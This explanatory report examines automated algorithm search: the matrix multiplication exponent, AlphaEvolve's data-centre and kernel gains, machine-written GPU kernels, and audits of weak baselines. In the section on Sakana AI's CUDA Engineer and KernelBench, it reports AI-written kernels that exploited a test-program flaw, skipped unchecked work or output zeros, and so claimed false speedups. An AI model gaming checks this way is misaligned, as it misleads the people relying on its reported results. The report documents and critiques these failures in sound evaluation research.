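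Fast schemes can also be less accurate. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a₁₁ = 1,000, a₁₂ = 1, b₁₂ = 0 and b₂₂ = 1. The standard method gives the correct top-right entry, 1,000 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Strassen's method gives m₃ = −1,000 and m₅ = 1,001, which rounds to 1,000, so the entry comes out as 0. These errors grow with each level of recursion. Some schemes have smaller errors than others, but greater accuracy can require more operations. Among the 48-product variants in the University of Lille's catalogue, the most accurate has an operation count with a leading factor above 9 for large matrices, compared with just over 7 for the variant that uses the fewest operations.

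A software library has to handle matrices that are small, oddly shaped or badly scaled, and the standard method is usually better for these. AlphaEvolve's practical success with matrix multiplication, in training Google's AI models, came from a better way to divide a large multiplication into pieces.

### From 3 to 2.371

The search for a lower exponent has been separate from practical computing for decades. Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, lists the records, which include these:

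| Year | Researchers | Exponent below |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.7799 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 |
| 1982 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.4955 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3729 |
| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 |

The large improvements came from new ideas. In 1979 Dario Bini and colleagues allowed approximate schemes whose error shrinks toward zero, and Bini showed that any such scheme can be converted into an exact one with the same exponent. Arnold Schönhage then showed that an efficient way of doing several separate matrix multiplications together also lowers the exponent.

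Since the late 1980s every record had come from the "laser method". Researchers start with a different calculation that takes unusually little computation, combine many copies of it, and set some of the variables to zero so that the rest splits into separate matrix multiplications. The exponent depends on how many of these remain and how large they are. Don Coppersmith and Winograd found an excellent starting calculation, and over the next 35 years others lowered the exponent by 0.0041 by refining the choice of which variables to keep.

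In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a wide class of variants of this approach could never reach an exponent of 2.3078. Their result limited what tuning could achieve, much as an encoding limits the designs that a search can reach. It did not rule out reaching that exponent with a different method.

### Tuning the known method

In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the record from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. The team included Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who had held earlier records. By then, choosing what to keep had become an optimization problem in which any solution that satisfies the constraints proves a bound. The previous record used three levels of detail. A fourth level allows better bounds but raises the number of variables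 from about 25,000 to 7 million.

The team rewrote the problem so that it could run gradient-based optimization at the fourth level on parallel hardware, which lowered the exponent by 0.000097. It then used AlphaEvolve to improve the optimization program, which brought the total reduction to 0.000162. AlphaEvolve contributed about 40% of this very small improvement. Even for matrices a million wide, lowering the exponent by 0.000162 reduces the work by only 0.2%, if nothing else changes.

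Further tuning had even less effect. Zadeh used symmetries to cut the problem to 212,820 quantities and lowered the exponent by another 0.000018, to 2.37115924. The result comes with an exact certificate that anyone can check. The paper is dated October 6, 2026, four days after an OpenAI manuscript lowered the exponent to 2.25.

### A new argument reaches 9/4

OpenAI's model started from the multiplication of polynomials instead of the laser method. In late September it proved a bound of 2.258 for matrices of complex numbers, and on October 2 it proved 9/4. Polynomials are a promising starting point because multiplying them requires few multiplications of numbers. The product of a polynomial with a coefficients and one with b coefficients has a + b − 1 coefficients. Its values at a + b − 1 points determine all of them, so that many multiplications are enough, instead of ab. Amanov and colleagues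 add that the simplest case, a constant times a polynomial, is the same calculation as a single number times a row of a matrix.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a version of the proof whose central trick takes only a few lines. The aim is to multiply one polynomial A by c + 1 others, P₁ to P_(c+1), using only c multiplications. First form the differences E_j = P_j − zP_(j+1), where multiplying by z shifts every coefficient up one place. Multiply each difference by A, shift the results and add them. Nearly everything cancels:

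AE₁ + zAE₂ + … + z^(c−1)AE_c = AP₁ − z^c·AP_(c+1)

If c is large enough, the two remaining terms occupy separate places, so one can read off AP₁ and use it to recover the other products one by one. So far there is no gain, because each E_j is one coefficient longer than the polynomials it came from, which cancels the saving.

The gain comes from using the gap between the two remaining terms. Another polynomial Q, multiplied by ε, which stands for a vanishingly small number, fits into the differences without lengthening them. The middle part of the product AQ then appears in the gap, and ε keeps the rest of AQ from affecting the other results. This way, c multiplications give c + 2 results. OpenAI's proof contained a version that obtained three results from one multiplication, and Pass generalized it.

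For polynomials of length L, with c = 3L, the number of results grows by a factor of 1 + 2/c while the length grows by 1 + 3/c. By repeating the trick in many variables, Pass can come as close as desired to the exponent

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

At c = 10 the exponent is 2.367, lower than any the laser method had produced. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 9/4.

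OpenAI's argument proved that fast algorithms exist but did not construct them. Pass's argument gives an explicit algorithm that uses only whole-number arithmetic, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gives another. Amanov and colleagues proved the bound for every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. They also treated matrices that aren't square. Multiplying an n-by-√n matrix by a √n-by-n matrix takes only slightly more than n² operations. The answer has n² entries, so the exponent for that shape cannot be lowered further.

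The distance from 3 to 2.25 divides as follows:

| Step | Exponent | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| People, 1969 to 2025 | 3 → 2.371339 | 83.8% |
| Tuning, with AlphaEvolve, August 2026 | 2.371339 → 2.371177 | 0.02% |
| OpenAI's new argument, September and October 2026 | 2.371177 → 2.25 | 16.2% |

The new argument lowered the exponent by 0.121, about 750 times as much as the tuning in August. The last comparable advance was Coppersmith and Winograd's, from 2.479 to 2.3755 in the 1980s. For matrices a million wide, a reduction of 0.121 would cut the work to less than a fifth if the constant factors were equal, but the new algorithm's are enormous, which is why Pass calls it "galactic". The earlier record methods also have enormous constants. They overtake Strassen's only for extremely large matrices (Quanta Magazine, 2022), and nobody uses them in practice.

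Tuning a method and inventing one require different abilities. Dupont and colleagues had a formula that scored any candidate, so a program could improve the score millions of times without understanding why a candidate was good. But nothing in that formula could lead the program to replace Coppersmith and Winograd's starting calculation with polynomials. Once the new starting point existed, several groups of mathematicians simplified and extended the proof within weeks, so the main obstacle was probably the idea rather than the length of the argument.

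### Proof that 9/4 is the limit

Before the autumn of 2026, the only known lower bound on the exponent was 2, which holds because any method must write down n² entries. Alman and Li (2026) note that researchers often conjectured that 2 was also the true value. Strassen was an exception. According to Quanta Magazine, he said "no" five times in a row when Vassilevska Williams asked him whether exponent 2 was achievable.

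Amanov and colleagues had shown in October that the polynomial argument could not go below 9/4, but a different argument might have. On November 24 OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no argument can, so ω is exactly 9/4. OpenAI also had the value checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) and *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) describe how the proof works.

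It assigns a "price" to every tensor in such a way that no calculation can turn a cheaper tensor into a more expensive one. The prices come from geometry. Take three arms of length 1 that meet at a point, like a tripod, so that the path between any two tips has length 2. Multiplying q-by-q matrices involves three shared indices, one for each pair of tips, and its price is (2 + 2 + 2) log q. The price of r separate multiplications of numbers is (8/3) log r. If r multiplications are enough for the matrices, then

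6 log q ≤ (8/3) log r, and therefore r ≥ q^(9/4)

The hard part was proving that a consistent assignment of these values exists. The proof assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and uses it to compress a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating the compression would make these networks use fewer resources than another theorem allows, so no such algorithm can exist.

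The result also shows that there was less room for improvement than earlier estimates allowed. With 2 as the lower bound, the 2025 record of 2.371339 could have been as much as 0.371 above the best possible exponent. It was actually 0.121 above, and OpenAI's October result closed that gap. A more capable designer could still find algorithms with much smaller constants, but not a lower exponent.

The new theorem gives only a weak bound for small matrices. It implies that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. For n = 4 this gives a minimum of 12, which is weaker than the obvious minimum of 16 for a matrix with 16 entries. The new bound exceeds n² only when n is larger than 16. For recursive schemes such as Strassen's, the formula for ω gives a slightly better minimum of 4^(9/4), or 23 products after rounding up, but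 Bläser's theorem of 2003 already gave 34. The best known scheme uses 48, so the possible improvement for 4-by-4 matrices could be anything from zero to 29%.

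## What do gains in parts add up to in a whole computing system?

In May 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve had made a routine for training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. A scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve also recovers 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres. Other groups have reported much larger speedups for single routines, some a hundredfold, but the largest came from faulty tests.

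### Stranded processors and memory

A program called Borg assigns jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs processors and memory from the same machine. If a machine runs out of memory while 12 of its processors are idle, it can't accept another job, and those processors are "stranded". Borg has to place jobs as they arrive, without knowing what will come next.

Borg first finds the machines that could run a job and then ranks them, partly by a formula. AlphaEvolve started from the formula in use and arrived at a very short replacement. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

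−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and a higher score is better. The last two terms in the brackets add up to 2 when c equals m and to more when they differ, so the formula favours machines whose free processors and memory match the proportions of the job. The other two terms favour machines with plenty of both.

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free scores −3, and one with 16 processors and 20 gigabytes free scores about −4.6, so the formula ranks the first higher. After taking the job, the first machine would still have room for another like it, while the second would have 12 processors free but only 4 gigabytes of memory.

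Novikov and colleagues developed the formula in a simulator using past workloads and tested it on recent ones that the search had not used. Google then deployed it across its whole fleet, where measurements agreed with the simulator. Google chose the formula over a system trained by deep reinforcement learning because the formula performed better and engineers could read and debug it.

Google measured this gain across its whole fleet, so it needs no conversion from part to whole. The room for improvement is unknown because the paper doesn't report how much capacity was stranded before. The new formula would have recovered about a third of the stranded capacity if that was 2% of the fleet, but only 7% if it was 10%. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, called Google's efficiency gains impressive but said the company had published too little for him to evaluate them.

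### Cutting matrices into tiles

The 23% speedup was in a kernel (a routine that runs on a GPU or TPU) that multiplies matrices. Large matrices don't fit in a chip's fast memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. Multiplying two b-by-b tiles takes about 2b³ operations on 2b² numbers, or b operations for every number loaded. Larger tiles therefore need less data movement, but they take up more of the fast memory and can waste work at the edges. For example, it takes five tiles of width 256 to span a matrix 1,100 numbers wide, and they cover 1,280. For a square result, the padding adds 35% to the area. Tiles of width 128 add only 10% but need twice as much data movement.

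The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. Engineers can time many sizes for every new shape, which interrupts research, or they can write a rule that chooses the size. AlphaEvolve improved such a rule. Google collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half for testing. On average, the kernel ran 23% faster with the new rule than with the one Google's experts had written. Novikov and colleagues don't compare the new rule with timing every size, which would have shown how much faster a better choice of tiles could make the kernel. The search took days. The same work had previously taken engineers several months according to the technical paper, or weeks according to Novikov and colleagues' announcement.

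Amdahl's law gives the kernel's share of Gemini's training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%, of its own time. If that saving is 1% of the total training time, the kernel took up 1/18.7 of the total, or about 5%. Because the 1% is rounded, the share could be anywhere from 2.7% to 8%. An infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5% of the training time. Matrix multiplication as a whole takes up far more than that in models of this kind, so most of it must have run in code that the new rule didn't affect.

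### An attention kernel and its baseline

AlphaEvolve also worked on attention, the calculation a language model uses to weigh each word in a text against the others. FlashAttention, the usual method, does this tile by tile so that the chip never has to store the full table of weights. For one model Google runs on GPUs, AlphaEvolve sped up the FlashAttention kernel by 32% ("up to" 32.5% in the announcement) and the code around it by 15%. Together these changes save between 13% and 24% of the time this part of the model takes. Google gave no figure for the whole model.

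Google's engineers had written the kernel in a higher-level language, and the company's XLA compiler had translated it into the low-level instructions that AlphaEvolve edited. Novikov and colleagues describe these instructions as already highly optimized, but they also say that engineers don't normally edit code at this level. The 32% is therefore a gain over the compiler's output, not over the versions of FlashAttention that specialists write by hand for a particular chip.

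Some of those versions run close to the hardware's limit. *AutoKernel* (2026) reports that FlashAttention-2 reaches 50 to 73% of the theoretical peak speed of Nvidia's A100 chip and that FlashAttention-3 reaches 85% on the H100. A kernel at 85% of peak can become at most 1.18 times as fast, so a 32.5% speedup is possible only for a kernel that starts at 75% of peak or below. Before the speedup, Google's kernel could have been as well tuned as FlashAttention-2, or much worse.

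### Expert libraries and plain code

Since 2025 many groups have used language models to write GPU kernels. They often measure the result against PyTorch, the software in which most researchers build neural networks. *AdaExplore* (2026) is unusually informative because it compares the same kernels with libraries written by experts as well:

| Operation | Speed relative to PyTorch | Speed relative to expert library |
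|---|---|---|
| Normalization | 7.22× | 1.75× |
| Attention | 18.17× | 0.15× |
| Matrix multiplication | not given | 0.42× |

The attention kernel has the largest speedup over PyTorch, yet it is 6.5 times slower than the experts' version. The plain PyTorch code must have been about 118 times slower than the experts' version, so almost any competent kernel would have beaten the PyTorch code.

PyTorch is much harder to beat on single operations, because it passes many of them to Nvidia's own libraries. According to *CuTeGen* (2026), most machine-written kernels fail to beat it on these operations. Some that succeed do so by relaxing a requirement. *CuTeGen* examined kernels from a rival system, CudaForge, and found that 24% of the reported speedups came with lower numerical precision.

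Nvidia ran the toughest test so far. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, gave an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 the source code of FlashAttention-4 and the manuals for Nvidia's B200 chip. They let it improve an attention kernel for seven days without human help, then used the same method on other kernels. All the baselines below are expert code:

| Kernel | Baseline | Speed relative to baseline |
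|---|---|---|
| Causal attention | Nvidia's cuDNN library | 1.004–1.035× |
| Causal attention | FlashAttention-4 | 1.05–1.105× |
| Triangle attention (protein models) | Nvidia's cuEquivariance | 1.05–1.06× |
| Grouped matrix multiplication | OpenAI's reference | 1.10× |
| Sparse attention | MiniMax's version | 1.49× |
| Mixture of experts | FlashInfer-Bench | 1.60× |
| Gated DeltaNet | Flash Linear Attention | up to 4.1× |

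Causal attention, which most chatbots use, weighs each word only against earlier ones. It is among the most heavily optimized kernels in AI, and it had the smallest gains. The kernels near the bottom of the table are mostly newer or more specialized, so fewer people have worked on them.

The gains in attention are also about as large as the differences between expert-written libraries. cuDNN was faster than FlashAttention-4 on causal attention in every setting used for the search, but on a wider set of 80 input sizes, FlashAttention-4 was about 7% faster on average. The agent's kernel was 10% faster than cuDNN and 3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on that wider set, but a user who already picked the faster library for each input would gain less than 3%.

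NVIDIA says FlashAttention-4 reaches 1,605 trillion operations per second, or 71% of the chip's maximum. The agent's best result, 1,668 trillion, is therefore about 74% of that maximum. On the same chip, a future attention kernel could run that case at most 1.36 times as fast as the agent's, unless it used fewer operations.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the "AI CUDA Engineer", a system that writes kernels (programs that run on GPUs) in Nvidia's CUDA. The company said these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's, but outsiders who tested them couldn't reproduce the speedups. A Twitter user found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the test program, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers (Import AI, 2025). In a correction quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance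 Gains*, the company admitted this exploit and others and said it had tightened the tests.

Seven months later the company published a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which it ran its system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard test for machine-written kernels. The average speedup was 3.13× (68% less time), but it fell to 1.49× (33% less time) when tasks with loopholes were left out. Some kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast because they skipped work that the test didn't check. Others were correct but worked well only for the input size the system had tuned them on.

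The episode made other researchers more careful. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* changed problem sizes and numerical settings after users reported weaknesses. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) screened Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels for cheating before using it as a baseline.

Loopholes remained, however. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that on 4 of 60 KernelBench problems, a kernel that outputs only zeros passes the test at the precision they used. In one of these problems, each row of the correct output contains 393,216 positive numbers that add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025, but the test accepts errors of up to 0.01. Another kernel scored a 283-fold speedup while writing only 0.3% of its output.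 The researchers investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible. A different faulty kernel, with a believable 1.74-fold speedup, remained their best result for two days.

### How much of the work a better kernel can reach

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much of the running time of real models such kernels could affect. They separated operations that already use highly tuned libraries from those where a new kernel has a reasonable chance:

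| Workload | Time in tuned libraries | Time open to new kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters, in use | 85.9% | 8.9% |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, in use | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| The same model, in training | 64.4% | 16.1% |
| Recommender system, in training | 32.5% | 41.9% |
| Recommender system, in use | 37.4% | 58.2% |

The language model GPT-5.6 wrote kernels that beat the fastest PyTorch version on 22 of 56 KernelBench problems, with a median speedup of 1.235×, which cuts running time by 19%. If it did equally well on the open part of the smaller language model, it would save 16.8% × 22/56 × 19%, or 1.3% of the total running time. For the larger one, it would save 0.7%. Agarwal and colleagues list savings of 1.3 to 2.5% for language models in their table, but those figures appear to use the higher success rate they measured on recommender kernels. In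 their summary, they write "roughly 1%". They estimate a saving of 8.6% for the recommender system in use, where one new kernel can often replace several old ones.

Training has another part with almost no room for improvement. After each training step, the optimizer reads every parameter and its correction and writes the new value back. This moves 6 bytes per parameter, or 88 gigabytes for 14.7 billion parameters. At the 1.5 terabytes per second that the chip achieves in practice, moving the data should take 59 milliseconds, and the measured time was 56 milliseconds. This update took 18.2% of the training time.

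The 1% estimate assumes that the tuned libraries can't be improved, but Nvidia's agent did improve attention slightly. If all the tuned code in the larger language model ran 3.5% faster, the whole model would take 2.9% less time to run, about four times the saving from the open part. As with aircraft wings and brackets, a small gain in the largest part can improve the whole more than a big gain in a smaller part.

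### The case for calling 1% large, and for calling it small

A 1% saving in computing is worth a lot of money to a large AI company. Brown, in *Sakana AI*, cites an estimate of more than $500 million for the computing in a single GPT-5 training run, so 1% of that would be over $5 million, enough to pay for many engineers. Google's data centres used about 31 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 3.5 gigawatts. If power use is roughly proportional to capacity, 0.7% of the fleet corresponds to about 25 megawatts of machines that Google doesn't have to build or supply. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* calls the saving "a staggering efficiency gain at Google's scale". The formula keeps recovering capacity without further work.

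The same gains are tiny compared with the growth of AI computing. Brown writes that the computing used to train leading models has grown about ten-thousandfold since 2020. At that rate, a 1% saving equals two or three days of growth.

Small savings could still add up if a company kept finding them. Ten successive savings of 1% cut the total by 9.6%, and 69 of them halve it. But they can't all come from one part of the system. Gemini's matrix kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so the company would have to find many other parts where it could save 1% of the total.

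### Whether repeated rounds keep yielding

Nvidia's seven-day run gives the most detailed record of successive improvements to one mature kernel. The agent tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 versions. Speed rose in a few jumps separated by long plateaus. Chen and colleagues analyse three of these jumps. In the largest, at version 20, the agent removed a branch, much as DeepMind had done in sorting, and gained 8.1% on non-causal attention. Versions 30 and 33 added 1.1% and 2.1%. The team describes the overall pattern as diminishing returns, but notes that the search might not have reached the best possible kernel.

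More computing brought further gains on a different attention kernel, one for generating text. A single 24-hour run reached 18.4 microseconds. The best of eight separate 32-hour runs reached 15.5, and eight runs that shared their results every four hours reached 14.7. Nvidia's agent also needed a supervisor program to redirect it when it got stuck. Without the supervisor, the 24-hour result was 34.6 microseconds. Simply asking a model to try again can produce no gain. When Agarwal and colleagues had a model improve 11 working kernels over two rounds, the combined speedup was 1.000×, and the model returned one kernel unchanged although it was 67 times slower than the baseline.

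At Google, later gains have come from other parts of the system. In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut by 20% the extra writing that Google's Spanner database does when it stores data. It also suggested compiler changes that shrank the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. They give no fleet-wide effect for either change and report no second improvement to the scheduling formula or Gemini's training time. Google's product page, by Tamulevičius, still quotes the original gains of 0.7% and 1%. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, which suggests that its code had much more room for improvement than Gemini's.

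New hardware can also bring back room for improvement that engineers had used up. FlashAttention-3 reached 85% of the H100's peak, but on the next generation of chips FlashAttention-4 reached only 71%, even after months of manual work.

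## How often does automated search beat the best known design?

Companies and researchers seldom report the designs that a search failed to improve, so famous successes don't show how often such searches succeed. The most complete count of successes and failures comes from mathematics, where AlphaEvolve beat the best known result on 23 of 67 problems. Audits that repeat published comparisons using better baselines suggest that many gains reported in other fields are overstated and some aren't real.

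### From 50 problems to 67

Google tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems before announcing it in May 2025. A typical problem is to arrange points, shapes or numbers so that some quantity is as large or as small as possible, which means a program can score any attempt. Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and beat it in 20%.

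Davis objected that Google had described only the 13 problems with improvements and none of the 37 or more without. Google said it left the others out "to avoid clutter". It also had not said how many attempts, how much computing or how much staff time each result took. Davis also doubted the importance of some of the records, including one for the kissing number, which is the number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593, but the proven upper limit is 868. Davis asked whether the team had tried other dimensions and failed.

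Six months later, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues answered part of this criticism in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They tested AlphaEvolve on 67 solved and unsolved problems from the literature and aimed to report on every problem they tried, including those they tried only briefly. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved the best known solution "in a small way" on 23 problems (34%), matched it on 36 (54%) and fell short on 8 (12%).

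The 34% is too low in one respect, because at least nine of the problems already had a proven answer that no search could have improved, such as the largest sofa that fits around a corner. Without those nine, the success rate is 23 out of 58, or 40%. In other problems, AlphaEvolve looked for counterexamples to famous conjectures, and these may not exist.

In another respect, the 34% is too high, because one problem can include many attempts. In one problem, the goal is to fit a given number of copies of a shape inside the smallest possible larger copy of that shape. The team tried dozens of combinations of shape and number of copies, and reported improvements for 11 hexagons, 12 hexagons and 11 cubes. For the kissing number, the team listed dimensions 1 to 11 and reported an improvement only in dimension 11.

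AlphaEvolve mostly matched the best known results on problems that people had already searched thoroughly. It matched the best known arrangements of up to 50 electrons on a sphere and about 60 entries in a table of the largest polyhedra with all their corners on a sphere, but improved none of them. It did badly when a good solution depended on a pattern it hadn't found. In one problem, the goal is to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running sum of every d-th term, for any d, stays between −2 and 2. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 by itself, and 380 after the team suggested a type of pattern to try.

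Searches in computing have had broadly similar success rates, with 26% of AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication schemes beating the best known scheme and 39% of GPT-5.6's kernels beating PyTorch. The similarity may be a coincidence, since PyTorch is a very different baseline from a mathematical record.

### How far the records moved

For some of the problems, a proven limit gives a minimum for the share of the headroom that AlphaEvolve recovered.

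| Problem | Old record | AlphaEvolve | Proven limit | Gain | Headroom recovered, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.379005 | 0.0007% | 0.1% |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 868 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lowest peak when a function overlaps itself | 1.5099 | 1.5032 | 1.28 | 0.4% | 3% |
| Small sets whose differences cover every number up to n | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | 2.434 | 0.7% | 8% |
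| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.3333 | 1.2% | 7% |
| Routing traffic around a ring network | 1.1 | 1.119 | 1.357 | 1.7% | 7% |
| Flattest overlap of a function with itself | 0.8892 | 0.961 | 1 | 8.1% | 65% |

Some of the shares may be low because the proven bounds are loose. For the problem in the last row, a quick AlphaEvolve run raised the record by only 0.8%, to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then reached 0.9016 using gradient-based optimization. After seeing this, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. This run also used gradient methods and reached 0.961, ten times the gain from the first run.

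For one problem, the maximum possible improvement is now known exactly. The problem is to split N!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to N, into N factors so that the smallest factor is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve started from a program by the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, so it was unlikely to do worse. Georgiev and colleagues list 20 values of N between 80 and 600 where it did better, and an exact method later found the optimum for each. The smallest factors for those 20 values add up to 1,789 for Sutherland's program, 1,825 for AlphaEvolve and 1,841 for the optimum. The possible improvement over Sutherland's program was therefore 2.9%, and AlphaEvolve achieved 69% of it. It reached the optimum for 10 of the 20 values.

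### How long the records lasted

People beat several of AlphaEvolve's records within months of Google's announcement in May 2025. Mathematicians raised the sums-and-differences record from 1.1584 to 1.173050 and then to 1.173077, a slightly larger gain than AlphaEvolve's. Their methods were closer to those behind the record AlphaEvolve had beaten. Others improved the later decimal places of AlphaEvolve's circle packings, but a short new run of AlphaEvolve then beat their results. Georgiev and colleagues say further gains on circle packing depend largely on how much computing power people use.

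Other programs have also matched or improved on earlier results. *EvoX* (2026) describes a system that used newer language models to match or beat AlphaEvolve on five of seven problems within 100 iterations. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that three different models beat AlphaEvolve's best score on one problem. With extra time, a small model with downloadable weights also beat that score, by 0.06%. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that, for $28, broke ten records on Packomania, an online table of the best known packings. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) reports improved packings from general-purpose optimization software.

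If a $28 search can beat a record, there was room for improvement, but probably few people had tried hard to find it. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the 67-problem study's results in a few months. His team needed a day or two for each, though they were not experts in many of the fields. Some of the records have been harder to beat. The researcher Damek Davis tried a range of optimization methods on the lowest-peak problem and could not beat AlphaEvolve's result.

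### The same results from simple sampling

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether simpler searches could do as well on nine of AlphaEvolve's original problems. AlphaEvolve is not public, so the paper compared two much simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, using the same family of language models and $20 per problem. In independent sampling, a model writes many programs from the same prompt and the best one is kept. In batch sampling, the model writes a batch, receives a random selection of the programs that ran, and writes another batch. Neither of these simpler methods favours high-scoring programs during the search.

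Batch sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Batch sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably with less computing. It did much worse than AlphaEvolve on the kissing number, reaching 438 compared with 593. The team had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have affected some of the nine comparisons. But at least one of the simple methods was also competitive in the other areas tested, including heuristics for combinatorial optimization problems such as routing and scheduling.

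The information people gave the system often mattered more than its search method. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with its standard prompt, which includes expert hints about packing circles, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. AlphaEvolve could not beat the old record for sets whose differences cover every number up to n until Georgiev and colleagues gave it code for a known construction.

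The representation mattered even more on a problem about how closely a function and its frequency spectrum can both be confined. AlphaEvolve and the three other methods all lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. But 0.3523 was a weak baseline. Georgiev and colleagues cite a bound of 0.3283 that other mathematicians had already reached with a different formulation, and an unpublished bound of 0.3102.

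### An audit of fluid simulation

The most thorough audit of baselines covers software that predicts how liquids and gases move, which engineers use to evaluate designs such as wings. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) found 82 papers that compared neural networks with the conventional software they were meant to replace, on speed or computation required. The neural network did better in 76 papers and worse in 4, and the results were similar or mixed in 2.

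McGreivy and Hakim checked the 76 wins against two rules. A paper had to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and its conventional solver had to be efficient for the problem. They gave papers the benefit of the doubt, but 60 of the 76 (79%) still broke at least one rule. Another 14 clearly passed, and 2 were doubtful.

Speed comparisons should account for accuracy. Suppose a conventional solver takes 80 seconds to run a two-dimensional simulation with an error of 0.1%, and a neural network takes one second with an error of 3%. The solver can also run faster if it is allowed more error. Making its grid and time steps four times coarser reduces the work by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so it finishes in 1.25 seconds. For a common type of solver, the error would grow 16-fold to 1.6%, which is still lower than the network's. The network is therefore at most 1.25 times as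 fast when the solver is allowed the same error, and a slightly coarser grid would probably eliminate even that advantage.

The pair also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional solver won seven. One reported speedup of 1,000 times fell to 7, and another network reported to be 24 times as fast was actually 10 times slower. They mostly chose highly cited papers on simple problems, so conventional solvers may not win 70% of comparisons across the whole field. The largest gains were the least reliable, as with Sakana AI's hundredfold kernel speedups. Of the 60 papers with weak baselines, 11 report speedups of a thousandfold or more, while none of the 14 whose baselines were strong enough reports one above fivefold.

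Unreported failures are harder to count, but McGreivy and Hakim estimated them using 60 papers on a type of neural network that researchers in the field know to be slower than conventional solvers. Only 7 of the 60 mention its relative speed, 5 of them in the abstract. Among the 76 papers with favourable results, 61 give the comparison in the abstract. Researchers evidently tend to report speed only when it favours their method. McGreivy and Hakim graded the papers themselves, and their review covers only fluid problems, so the proportions may be different in chip or antenna design.

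### Luck, budgets and maxima

A comparison with a good baseline can also mislead. Suppose two layout programs are equally good, and the results of each vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2%. If a researcher compares the best of 20 runs of the new program with a single run of the old one, the new one will seem about 3.7% better, on average.

If the 20 runs produced layouts that really differ in quality, an engineer should use the best one. But that result doesn't show that the new program is better, because the old one would have done as well with 20 runs. If the variation comes from the measurement, the gain disappears when someone measures the layout again. Gideoni and colleagues saw this in searches for the best way to combine several language-model calls to solve competition mathematics problems. Each search picked its winner after only three noisy evaluations. On new questions,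 the winners' accuracy fell sharply, and all of them did worse than taking the model's most common answer.

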